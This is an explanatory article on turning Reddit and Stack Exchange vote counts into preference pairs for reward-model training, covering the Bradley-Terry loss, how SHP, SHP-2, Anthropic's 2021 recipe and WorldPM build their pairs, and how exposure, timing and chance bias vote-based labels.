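# Reddit and Stack Exchange votes as preference data for training language models

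## What votes record and why reward models are trained on them

Reddit and Stack Exchange are websites where people answer one another's questions and vote on the replies. Reddit is divided into topic forums called subreddits, such as one for cooking questions and another for legal advice. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. On both, readers can upvote or downvote any reply, and the site displays a net score, roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes. The votes are meant to help readers find good replies, but AI researchers also use them to make preference pairs. When two replies to the same question have different scores, a researcher can label the higher-scoring one "better" and the other "worse". Developers use pairs like this to train language models to give responses that people like.

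The best-known collection is Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. According to Stanford's 2023 dataset card, SHP is mainly intended for training reward models.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for better responses. Training one is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. Developers usually start from an existing language model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing that model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number.

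Nobody supplies the correct number for any response. The training data hold only comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their strengths. Let *s_w* be the reward model's score for the preferred response to a prompt and *s_l* its score for the rejected one. Then:

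$$P(\text{preferred response wins}) = \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ converts any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance.

Training adjusts the model so that the preferences in the data become probable under this formula. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average over the dataset *D* of the negative logarithm of that probability:

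$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big]$$

The pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if one point lower. The correction is stronger in the second case.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt would change nothing. A reward model's output is therefore meaningful only in comparison with its outputs for other responses to the same prompt. Net scores have a similar limitation. A comment in a busy subreddit collects more votes than an equally good one in a quiet subreddit, which is one reason researchers pair replies from the same thread. Training also ignores the size of the gap between two net scores, so a pair with scores of 500 and 20 counts as much as a pair with scores of 12 and 11, unless the researchers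 filter or weight the pairs beforehand.

The formula assumes that a single scale can capture everything people care about in a response. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert doubts that human preferences meet this condition. They drift over time and depend on how the question is framed. For complicated choices they can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. Pairs taken from the net scores in one thread never form a cycle, because the scores rank the replies. But this consistency comes from adding up the votes, and it would appear even if every voter were inconsistent.

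Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues use, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average score, μ, from each response's score, *s_i*, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}$$

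Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. A penalty, the KL divergence, grows as the language model's output moves away from the starting model's, which limits how far training can change it.

The other use is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N candidate responses, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged and avoids the instabilities of reinforcement learning, but every answer takes N times as much computation to generate.

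Optimizing against a reward model favors whatever outputs score highest, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake. If jokes draw upvotes in threads where someone asked for help, a reward model trained on those threads may score jokes highly, and a language model trained against it would then tell more of them. What the votes record therefore matters much more than it would if the scores were only used to describe the data.

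### Elicited labels and community votes

Preference pairs conventionally come from elicited labels, which are judgements that someone was asked to give. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, usually written by language models, and says which is better. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface in which annotators reviewed a whole conversation and then rated their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, allowed ties. Developers mostly reduce such graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

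One widely used example is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains about 91,000 choices, by Stanford's count, that individual people made between a language model's responses in live conversations. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 contains the judgements of trained annotators. Lambert counts the HelpSteer series among the very few fully open human preference datasets with a published method.

Community voters, unlike recruited annotators, choose what they read and whether to vote. They react to a single reply, sometimes after reading only part of it, and may not have seen the reply that a researcher later pairs with it. The researcher then compares the two by subtracting one score from the other. Because readers who don't vote aren't recorded, a low score can mean that people disliked a reply, that they were indifferent to it, or that hardly anyone scrolled far enough to find it. Elicited labels mostly avoid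 this ambiguity because the annotator sees both responses and has to answer.

Some elicited labels resemble votes, such as those from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chat products, which also record a reaction to a single response. But the person clicking is judging an answer to their own question and doesn't see a running total of other people's reactions. Reddit voters generally see that total, and Stanford cautions that it influences them, so SHP's labels may differ from what independent votes would have produced.

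The two groups also work from different instructions. OpenAI gave the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, pages of guidance on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Voters get at most a few lines of guidance. Stack Overflow's *Why is voting important*, a help page for the company's workplace product, tells users to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear, but a voter can ignore this without anyone noticing.

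Votes provide preference data in large quantities. Lambert says a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Such contracts also often restrict the buyer from publishing the data. Wang and colleagues say the main obstacle to studying preference models at large scale is that manual annotation is hard to scale up. They assembled about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, more than 160 times Stanford's count for HH-RLHF. Each SHP label also pools the reactions of several people, so a careless voter distorts the data less than a careless annotator would.

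In exchange for this saving, researchers give up control over what is judged. They cannot ask Reddit users to compare a particular pair of responses or to judge a language model's output. SHP consists of comments written by people, whereas the reward model will score text written by machines. Stanford presents this difference as a strength because the two kinds of data can complement each other. Experiments are needed to show whether preferences learned from forum comments carry over to machine-written answers.

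### Voting and sorting on Reddit

A Reddit thread starts with a post, and other users reply to it in comments. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a study of Reddit voting, each logged-in user can vote once on a post, up or down. Comments work the same way. Reddit adds one point for the author, so a comment's net score is

$$\text{score} = 1 + \text{upvotes} - \text{downvotes}$$

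A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote has a score of 10, and one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes has a score of 21.

Readers can choose how Reddit orders the comments. The "top" order puts the highest net score first. *New “Best” comment sorting system*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, which adopted Reddit's alternative, explains the drawback: comments posted early are the ones people see first, and so they have a head start. The alternative, "best", dates from 2009 and ranks comments by the share of their votes that are upvotes, with a deduction for small samples. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), a blog post that examines Reddit's source code, describes the ranking value as the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for that share. With upvote share *p*, number of votes *n* and *z* = 1.96, the standard formula for such a bound, the Wilson score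 interval, is:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes an explanation by the cartoonist Randall Munroe that uses the two comments above. The formula gives the comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote a value of 0.62 and the comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes a value of 0.54, so "best" puts the first one higher. By net score, the second ranks well ahead. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes gets only 0.21. The deduction fades as votes come in, which takes about 25 votes for a comment that 85% of voters like, according to the 2019 blog post. SHP takes its labels from the net score, so they can differ from Reddit's own estimate of which comment readers liked better.

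*What Is Reddit?*, an introductory guide, describes other orders, including "new", which puts the latest comments first, and "controversial", which favours comments with many votes in both directions. Depending on a reader's settings, a comment with more downvotes than upvotes may not be visible, according to Pew Research Center's guide to Reddit's terms, so it has little chance to recover.

Voters do not always see a comment's score, because since 2013 subreddit moderators have been able to hide scores for a fixed period. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani used this feature to compare communities with visible and hidden scores. A dataset that combines subreddits may therefore include votes cast under both conditions.

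Reddit also withholds part of the count. It once showed separate totals of upvotes and downvotes, but altered them to frustrate spammers, a practice known as vote fuzzing. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* reported that Reddit later replaced these totals with the percentage of positive votes. SHP includes that percentage for each post but only the net score for each comment. A comment that 12 people liked and nobody disliked therefore has the same score in the data as one that 500 people liked and 488 disliked.

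### Voting and sorting on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange sites have a narrower purpose than Reddit. A user asks a question and others post answers. Each answer's net score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, with no extra point for the author. In 2009 Stack Overflow sorted answers from highest to lowest score by default, like Reddit's "top" sort, which gives early answers the same head start.

The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted, even if another has a higher score. They may have tried the solution, but they may also know too little to notice any errors in it.

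Voting rights depend on reputation, a points total that users earn mainly through other people's votes on their posts. On Stack Overflow, a user has historically needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote. Downvoting an answer takes two points from its author and one from the voter, according to the reputation help page for Stack Overflow's Teams product. Reddit has no comparable deduction for voters. Stack Overflow's rules make downvotes scarcer than upvotes, so a low score there probably reflects a lack of upvotes more often than active objection.

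Stack Overflow has recently loosened its rules on who can vote and what users can ask. In November 2025 Stack Overflow (2025) announced that it was extending voting to all users through "free votes", which newcomers can cast before they have earned the reputation to vote normally. Votes therefore no longer come only from people who had already contributed something that others valued. The site also used to close questions that asked for opinions or had no single accepted solution. On 19 February 2026 it opened its experiment with such questions to all users, as Stack Overflow (2026) reported the following month. A vote on an answer about which of two programming tools is more pleasant to use records something closer to taste than a vote on a bug fix does. The meaning of a vote depends on the rules in force when it was cast, and a dataset that spans many years will combine votes cast under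 different rules.

### Datasets built from votes

The idea of using these votes is older than SHP. Wang and colleagues credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with an early attempt, which trained reward models first on forum data and then on a smaller set of elicited labels. For their own project, WorldPM, Wang and colleagues compared pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, then used only Stack Exchange for the main training run.

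| Dataset | Year | Source of the votes | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 2023 | Reddit | 385,563 |
| WorldPM, comparison of forums | 2025 | Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora | 800,000 from each |
| WorldPM, main training set | 2025 | Stack Exchange | about 15 million |

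## How datasets turn vote counts into preference pairs

Suppose a Stack Exchange question has two answers, neither with any downvotes. Answer X has 20 upvotes. Answer Y has 12, and the asker has accepted it. A researcher building preference pairs has to label one answer as better or leave the pair out. Published methods give different results because they treat acceptance differently and because only some of them use posting order.

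### SHP and the timing rule

For SHP, Stanford's researchers looked for subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people mostly ask questions and value replies for being helpful. They also wanted replies to have some objective basis, so they preferred communities like askscience to ones like AskAmericans, where people answer from personal experience.

Reddit makes it very difficult to retrieve more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts, so the researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search function to look for the 25 posts most similar to each. They collected up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit this way. The sample probably leans towards the kinds of question that had already done well on Reddit.

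Two comments under a post form a pair only if they meet these conditions:

- The post is text rather than a link, dates from before 2023 and has a score of at least 10. Its author never edited it, and it is not marked as adult content.
- Both comments reply directly to the post and have scores of at least 2.
- Neither the post nor the comments come from moderators or deleted accounts, and the post's author wrote neither comment.
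- The two scores differ, and the higher-scoring comment did not appear before the other one.

Both comments in an SHP pair have a score of at least 2. Because Reddit adds a point for the author, even the "worse" comment has at least one more upvote than downvotes from other users. A reward model trained on SHP therefore gets no examples of comments that the community voted down.

The last condition accounts for the head start that earlier comments have in collecting votes. Stanford treats a higher score as a preference only when the higher-scoring comment was posted later.

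SHP drops a pair if the higher-scoring comment was posted first, which can remove a lot of data. Suppose a thread has three comments, posted at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, with scores of 50, 10 and 30. They could form three pairs, but SHP drops both pairs that include the 9:00 comment because it was posted first and scored highest. The only remaining pair has the 11:00 comment as the better response and the 10:00 comment as the worse one, so the most popular comment in the thread doesn't appear in the data at all. More generally, unless two comments share a timestamp, the first comment in a thread can appear only as the worse response and the last only as the better one.

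Stanford states the rule backwards in the first numbered condition on the dataset cards for SHP and its successor, SHP-2, which requires the preferred comment to come "no later than" the other. The rest of each card contradicts this. In the introduction, Stanford explains that a higher score shows a preference only if the comment came later. Stanford also notes that the field "seconds_difference", the number of seconds from the worse comment to the better one, is never negative.

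The examples on the SHP-2 card also follow the rule stated in the introduction. In one, a user of the Academia site asks how to answer an author who wants to know whether the user reviewed their paper. The preferred answer has a score of 5 and was posted 23,048 seconds (about 6.4 hours) after the other answer, which has a score of 2. Condition 1, taken literally, would exclude this pair. The condition is almost certainly a mistake, but anyone who rebuilt the dataset from it would keep the pairs that SHP is designed to discard.

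The rule sets no minimum interval between the two comments. In Stanford's other example, someone asks for the best way to take raspberries apart. One comment suggests an enzyme and scored 340, while the other describes how raspberry stains fade from a dress and scored 166. SHP keeps the pair because the enzyme comment came two seconds later. If it had come two seconds earlier, SHP would have dropped the pair, even though a two-second head start could hardly explain a 174-point lead.

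### Looser rules for Stack Exchange in SHP-2

SHP-2 contains 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Stanford kept the Reddit conditions and relaxed several of them for Stack Exchange:

| Condition | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the community | at least 100,000 subscribers | at least 50,000 |
| Score of the post | at least 10 | at least 5 |
| Score of each reply | at least 2 | anything except 0 |
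| Edited posts | excluded | allowed if the edits came before the replies |
| Comments collected per post | at most 50 | no limit |

Stanford says it used lower thresholds for Stack Exchange because stricter moderation there keeps the quality of the data up. SHP-2 includes answers with negative scores for the same reason. Stanford expects a voted-down answer on Stack Exchange to be inaccurate rather than abusive, and a reward model can learn from an inaccurate answer. This is plausible, though Stanford gives no figures on why these answers were voted down.

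Excluding scores of 0 while allowing −1 makes sense because a 0 on Stack Exchange often means that nobody voted, whereas a −1 means that at least one reader downvoted the answer. But the rule also excludes an answer with three upvotes and three downvotes, even though six readers voted on it.

The score ratio is the preferred response's score divided by the other's. Stanford describes it as always at least 1, but it is below 1 whenever the worse answer has a negative score. For example, scores of 5 and −2 give a ratio of −2.5, and scores of −1 and −3 give about 0.33. Stanford suggests that users may want to train only on pairs above a certain ratio, such as 2. On the Stack Exchange data, that filter would remove every pair in which the worse answer has a negative score, including the signal that Stanford wanted to keep.

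SHP-2's conditions don't depend on which answer was accepted. X leads Y by 20 to 12, so SHP-2 includes the pair with X preferred, unless X was posted first, in which case it leaves the pair out.

### Logarithmic scores and a bonus for acceptance

An older method labels Y as preferred. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built preference pairs from public copies of Stack Exchange and Reddit. They wanted millions of cheap pairs for what they call preference model pretraining, the first stage of training a reward model.

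For Stack Exchange, they first converted each answer's votes, *u*, to a new score:

$$s = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } u < 0 \\ \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a & \text{if } u \geq 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Askell and colleagues call *u* the number of upvotes, but since *u* can be negative, they presumably mean the net score.

Because the score is logarithmic, each extra point requires about twice as many votes as the last, so a ten-vote lead matters much more between answers with 2 and 12 votes than between answers with 500 and 510. Rounding then gives answers with similar vote counts the same score. Answers that were not accepted score 2 if they have 2 to 4 votes, 3 if they have 5 to 10, 4 if they have 11 to 21, and 5 if they have 22 to 44. Every answer with a negative vote total scores −1, whether the total is −1 or −20.

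X has 20 votes, and log₂(21) is about 4.39, which rounds to 4. Y has 12 votes, and log₂(13) is about 3.70, which also rounds to 4. Acceptance raises Y's score to 5, so Y is the preferred answer. Without the bonus, the two would tie and produce no pair.

Askell and colleagues sampled two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions without such a pair. This produced 5.8 million training pairs and 59,000 test pairs.

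Askell and colleagues used a simpler rule for Reddit. They sampled two chains of comments under the same post that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. The pairs can come from deep inside a conversation, whereas SHP uses only direct replies to the post. They removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and used only subreddits that they believed had the best data. Their list shares askscience and changemyview with SHP, but it also includes Showerthoughts, gaming and mildlyinteresting, where many posts don't ask a question. They left out AmItheAsshole, where people judge one another's conduct, because it overlapped with a dataset of moral judgements that they used later. This process produced 1.1 million training pairs.

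They don't describe a timing rule for either site. If X and Y were Reddit comments, X would win under this recipe regardless of which was posted first, but SHP would keep the pair only if X wasn't posted before Y.

Askell and colleagues then replaced each pair in which A beat B with two new pairs, a step they call binarization. In the first, A labeled "GOOD" beats A labeled "BAD". In the second, B labeled "BAD" beats B labeled "GOOD". This doubles the size of the dataset, and the reward model learns which label fits each response instead of comparing A with B directly. They did this because a model trained this way usually adapted better to new preference data.

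### The Hugging Face versions

Two datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, helped spread Askell and colleagues' scoring rule. The larger, stack-exchange-preferences, contains scored answers to Stack Exchange questions. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it has 10.8 million examples and describes a score based on upvotes and whether the answer was accepted.

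*StackExchange Paired* converts that collection into preference pairs, with the better-scoring answer first in each pair. It has at most ten pairs per question, in shuffled order, and the web formatting is converted to Markdown. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a tutorial on training Meta's LLaMA models, uses 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers to train a reward model and another 50,000 to test it.

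The scoring formula has changed slightly along the way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which uses the paired dataset, writes it as:

$$s = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } u \leq 0 \\ 1 + \lfloor \log_2(1+u) + 0.5 \rfloor & \text{if the asker accepted the answer} \\ \lfloor \log_2(1+u) + 0.5 \rfloor & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding 0.5 and rounding down is the same as rounding to the nearest whole number, so X and Y still score 4 and 5. The two versions differ when an answer has no votes. Askell and colleagues score it 0, or 1 if the asker accepted it, while the later version scores it −1 in both cases. The later version therefore ignores the asker's acceptance, which may be the only response an answer gets on a quiet site. It ranks an answer with a single upvote above an accepted answer with no votes, whereas the original rule scores them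 equally. Since many Stack Exchange answers have no upvotes, the choice could affect many pairs.

### WorldPM and the smallest possible lead

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues returned to the plain net score. They count acceptance as one extra upvote and treat any difference in score between two answers as a preference. Acceptance raises Y's score from 12 to 13, still below X's 20, so X is preferred. They don't describe any check on which answer was posted first.

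Acceptance therefore counts for far less in WorldPM than in Askell and colleagues' scheme. In the table, Y is always an accepted answer with 12 votes, and only X's vote count changes.

| Votes for X | Askell and colleagues | WorldPM | SHP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Y | Y | Y, unless Y came first |
| 13 | Y | no pair | X, unless X came first |
| 20 | Y | X | X, unless X came first |
| 30 | no pair | X | X, unless X came first |
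| 50 | X | X | X, unless X came first |

X needs 45 votes to beat Y under Askell and colleagues' rule and 14 under WorldPM's. Neither threshold is based on evidence about how much an asker's opinion should count relative to the voters'.

WorldPM's rule also means that a single vote can decide a label. Wang and colleagues report that most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer, and that most answers have fewer than ten upvotes and many have none. Requiring a large lead would therefore remove much of the data left after excluding single-answer questions. To test whether narrow leads did harm, they grouped pairs by score difference (1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more) and compared the results on five reward-model benchmarks.

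They conclude that the size of the lead made no significant difference, and the figures mostly support this. The pairs with the narrowest leads gave the lowest score on RewardBench, at 79.9 against 84.2 to 85.5 for the other groups, but the highest on RM-Bench, at 75.2 against 71.1 for the widest leads. If narrow leads were mostly noise, those pairs should have given consistently lower scores.

Stanford suggests instead that training on fewer pairs with a higher score ratio may help. The two positions don't directly conflict, because choosing pairs by ratio and choosing them by difference give different sets. The Academia answers, with scores of 5 and 2, have a ratio of 2.5 but differ by only 3 points, which would put them in WorldPM's second-narrowest group. The raspberry comments are 174 points apart but have a lower ratio, about 2.05.

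### Keeping votes and acceptance apart

A researcher can also keep acceptance and votes as separate labels, which avoids deciding how many votes acceptance is worth. The dataset can then record that the asker chose Y while the voters favoured X. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) does this for Stack Overflow, with each label covering 5,972 questions. It takes a third label from bounties, which are reputation points that a user offers for a good answer.

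Votes and acceptance are not independent, even as separate labels. The paper notes that askers can see the votes when they choose an answer, and that they may accept one early or never accept any. Voters see the answers in order of votes, with the accepted one marked, and both affect how likely they are to notice each answer. Some of Y's 12 votes may have come from people who noticed it because of the mark. A rule that adds a bonus for acceptance would then count the asker's choice twice.

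### How many pairs one question supplies

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of replies. A post with *n* replies has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 50 comments that SHP collects from a post could produce up to 1,225. The actual number is much lower because pairs must also satisfy the timing rule and the other conditions. Even so, Stanford warns that a few posts supply a disproportionate share of the data and that the same comment appears in many pairs, which makes it easy for a model to memorize particular comments. In one experiment, Stanford used no more than five pairs per post. It also divided the data into training and test sets by post, so no post appears in both.

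Askell and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling only two answers per question. The limit of ten pairs in *StackExchange Paired* is a compromise, since five answers with different scores already produce that many.

*Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring* (2024) reuses the logarithmic scale but compares each answer only with the highest-voted answer to the same question. A question with six answers gives at most five comparisons instead of fifteen, and none of them directly compares the second-best answer with the worst. The method produced only 1,804 rows of comparisons. For questions with a single answer, the researchers generated 6,872 additional answers to compare with the originals. No Stack Overflow user had voted on these generated answers.

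Communities can dominate a dataset just as individual posts can. SHP has 62,888 pairs from askengineers and 3,041 from asksocialscience, and its four largest subreddits (askengineers, askculinary, askbaking and changemyview) supply 53% of the total. *PrefPalette* (2025) instead takes 10,000 pairs from each of about 680 subreddits, about 6.8 million in all, so small and large subreddits count equally in training. In each pair, it treats the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one.

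## What must hold for a higher score to mean a preference

A comment's net score depends on how many people saw it as well as on how much they liked it. Let *V* be its exposure, *p* the share of viewers who upvote it and *q* the share who downvote it. On Reddit, where every comment starts with one point, the expected score is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = 1 + V(p - q)$$

The difference *p* − *q* is the comment's net approval rate. A researcher who labels the higher-scoring of two comments as preferred assumes that it also has the higher net approval rate. The scores alone aren't enough to check this. A score of 25 could come from 400 viewers with a net approval rate of 6%, from 1,000 viewers with 2.4%, or from 4,800 viewers with 0.5%, and SHP doesn't include the view counts needed to distinguish these cases.

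*Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (Lerman and Hogg, 2010) splits votes in a similar way for Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. In the model, the rate at which a story gains votes is the rate at which users find it times the chance that a user who sees it votes for it. Lerman and Hogg couldn't observe views either, so they estimated them from the site's layout, assuming, for example, that every visitor saw the front page first and that 30% went on to the list of new stories.

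### When the timing rule gives the right answer

Suppose two comments reply to the same post. The earlier one has exposure *V_E* and net approval rate *a_E*, and the later one has *V_L* and *a_L*. The later comment has the higher expected score when *V_L a_L* > *V_E a_E*. If both approval rates are positive, this is the same as:

$$\frac{a_L}{a_E} > \frac{V_E}{V_L}$$

If no more people saw the later comment than the earlier one, the right-hand side is at least 1, so *a_L* must be greater than *a_E*. This is the reasoning behind SHP's timing rule. The assumption about exposure is plausible because the earlier comment had been up longer, but posting order doesn't guarantee it. The table shows what happens in three situations.

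| Result | Earlier comment | Later comment | Higher approval | SHP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1,000 views at 2%, score 21 | 400 views at 6%, score 25 | later | later preferred |
| Lost pair | 1,000 views at 3%, score 31 | 400 views at 6%, score 25 | later | none |
| Wrong label | 1,000 views at 2.5%, score 26 | 1,500 views at 2%, score 31 | earlier | later preferred |

SHP excludes the middle pair because the earlier comment's lead could be due to its extra views, as it is in this example. The wrong label arises when Reddit's sorting places the later comment above the earlier one, so that more people see the later one. In a new thread, a few quick upvotes can be enough to cause this, and some readers sort by "new", which puts later comments first.

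SHP always labels the later comment as preferred, so whenever the earlier comment is better, SHP either drops the pair or mislabels it. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes a similar problem with search engines. If a user skips one result and clicks a lower one, researchers can infer that the user preferred the lower one. But these preferences always contradict the order on the page, so algorithms that learn from them tend to reverse that order unless researchers add a correction. Even without timestamps in its input, a reward model trained on SHP could learn to favour wording typical of late comments, such as "as others have said".

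The derivation also requires positive approval rates. SHP's minimum score of 2 makes these likely, but SHP-2 includes Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, and for these the timing rule can pick the wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people see an early answer with a net approval rate of −0.4%, and 400 see a later one with −0.5%. Their expected scores are −4 and −2. The later answer scores higher only because fewer people saw it, yet SHP-2 would label it as preferred. When both scores are negative, pairs are safer if the higher-scoring answer came first.

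Approval also depends on the viewer. The estimates in *Social Dynamics of Digg* (2012) imply that a typical story got votes from about 10% of the viewers who followed one of its earlier voters, 3% of those who followed its submitter, and 0.2% of everyone else. Suppose a subreddit's regulars upvote either of two comments 10% of the time and other readers do so 1% of the time. An early comment that reaches 100 regulars and 900 others gets 19 upvotes on average, while a later one that reaches 200 regulars and 200 others gets 22. The later comment scores higher with fewer than half the views, even though neither group likes it more. The assumption about exposure therefore has to hold for each kind of viewer, and even then a higher score shows only that at least one kind approves of the later comment more.

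In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) handle exposure differently, pairing two Reddit replies only if users posted them within an hour of each other. They also require a minimum difference in score. If exposure is then roughly equal, the higher-scoring reply is the better-liked one whichever came first, so their method can use pairs in which the earlier reply scored higher. In a fast-moving thread, though, a reply posted up to an hour earlier can still get much more exposure.

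*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the timing rule affects what a reward model learns. Its pairs come from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where users write stories in response to prompts. A small reward model trained without the rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. One trained with the rule reached 70%, though it strongly favoured longer stories. However, the test pairs also follow the timing rule, which gives an advantage to training data built the same way. The two training sets also differed in size and in their other filters, so the result doesn't establish that the rule brings labels closer to what readers prefer.

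### How often chance decides the winner

Even with equal exposure, one answer can beat another by luck. Suppose two answers have the same number of viewers and the same approval rate, and receive six upvotes between them and no downvotes. Each upvote is equally likely to go to either answer, so the split works like six coin tosses. The chance that the first answer leads by 4 to 2 or more is:

$$P(X \geq 4) = \frac{15 + 6 + 1}{64} \approx 0.34$$

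With 60 upvotes, the chance that it leads by 40 to 20 or more is only about 0.7%, although the ratio is the same.

A filter on score ratio ignores this difference and drops some of the strongest evidence. A split of 550 to 450 has a ratio of 1.22, so a filter that requires a ratio of 2 would remove it, even though two equally liked answers would produce a lead that large in the first one's favour less than 0.1% of the time. A better measure is the lead divided by the square root of the total number of votes. This gives 0.8 for 4 to 2, 2.6 for 40 to 20 and 3.2 for 550 to 450, and chance alone rarely produces a value above 2. Reddit's extra point also distorts the ratio between small scores. It turns 4 and 2 upvotes into 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.67, so this pair fails a filter of 2 on Reddit but passes on Stack Exchange.

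Filtering by ratio helps with unequal exposure. If the later comment has twice as many net upvotes as the earlier one, the label is right unless more than twice as many people saw the later comment. A minimum number of votes guards against chance, so it makes sense to use both. Fein and colleagues require at least 10 upvotes per story and a lead of at least 25% of the winner's total. The weakest pair they allow is 14 to 10. If two stories were equally liked, chance would still give the first a lead at least that large about 27% of the time.

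Downvotes add more noise. When only a small share of viewers vote, the standard deviation of a net score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is roughly the square root of all the votes cast:

$$\text{SD} \approx \sqrt{V(p+q)}$$

If a comment has 12 upvotes and no downvotes, its net score has a standard deviation of about 3.5. A comment with 500 upvotes and 488 downvotes also has a net score of 12, but the standard deviation is about 31, so its lead over a comment with a net score of 5 is very weak evidence of a preference. SHP's net scores alone are not enough to adjust for this difference in noise.

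These calculations assume that people vote independently, but voters who can see earlier totals may follow them. In an extreme model of this herding, called a Pólya urn, an answer's chance of getting the next upvote is its current upvotes plus one, divided by the two answers' combined upvotes plus two. Every possible split is then equally likely, so the first of two equal answers gets at least 40 of 60 upvotes about 34% of the time, compared with 0.7% under independent voting. Real voters are surely less suggestible, but the more they follow one another, the less a large number of votes reduces the risk that a lead arose by chance.

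A reward model can tolerate a good deal of random error. If 80% of the correct labels in a set of comparisons favour one kind of answer, and chance reverses a fifth of all labels, 68% will still favour it. The model learns a weaker preference in the right direction, which may help explain why narrow vote leads did so little harm in WorldPM. Errors that depend on the text are more serious. For example, if short jokes are quick to write and so tend to get early exposure, a dataset without a timing rule will train the model to score short jokes higher, and adding more data won't correct this.

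Errors are also correlated across pairs that share a comment. If the last of 50 comments in a thread gets a burst of extra views, those views alone can make it win as many as 49 pairs.

Minimum scores also distort the data. A comment that few people see needs high approval or good luck to reach the threshold, so the little-seen comments in the data have been luckier than average.

### Approving of a response and choosing it over another

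Even if researchers knew every comment's exact net approval rate, they still wouldn't know which of two comments people would choose if they had to pick one. Suppose 100 people read comments A and B and upvote each one they like. Sixty like both but think B is slightly better, and the other 40 like only A. A gets 100 upvotes and B gets 60, but B would win a direct vote by 60 to 40. A's higher score reflects the fact that everyone likes A, but a preference pair usually means that people would choose one comment over the other.

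Votes are closer to ratings of single responses than to direct choices between two responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choices 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Models trained on direct choices did better than models trained on ratings when annotators compared responses, but not when they rated them. According to Lambert, almost all developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

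The people who react are also a self-selected group. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as a user copying a chatbot's answer. They treat each signal as the product of two things, whether the user likes the response and whether the user is inclined to act:

$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

Here *Y\** is 1 if the user likes the response, *T* is 1 if the user acts on such feelings, and *Y* is 1 only if both are 1. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may still be satisfied with it. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, even if they like it.

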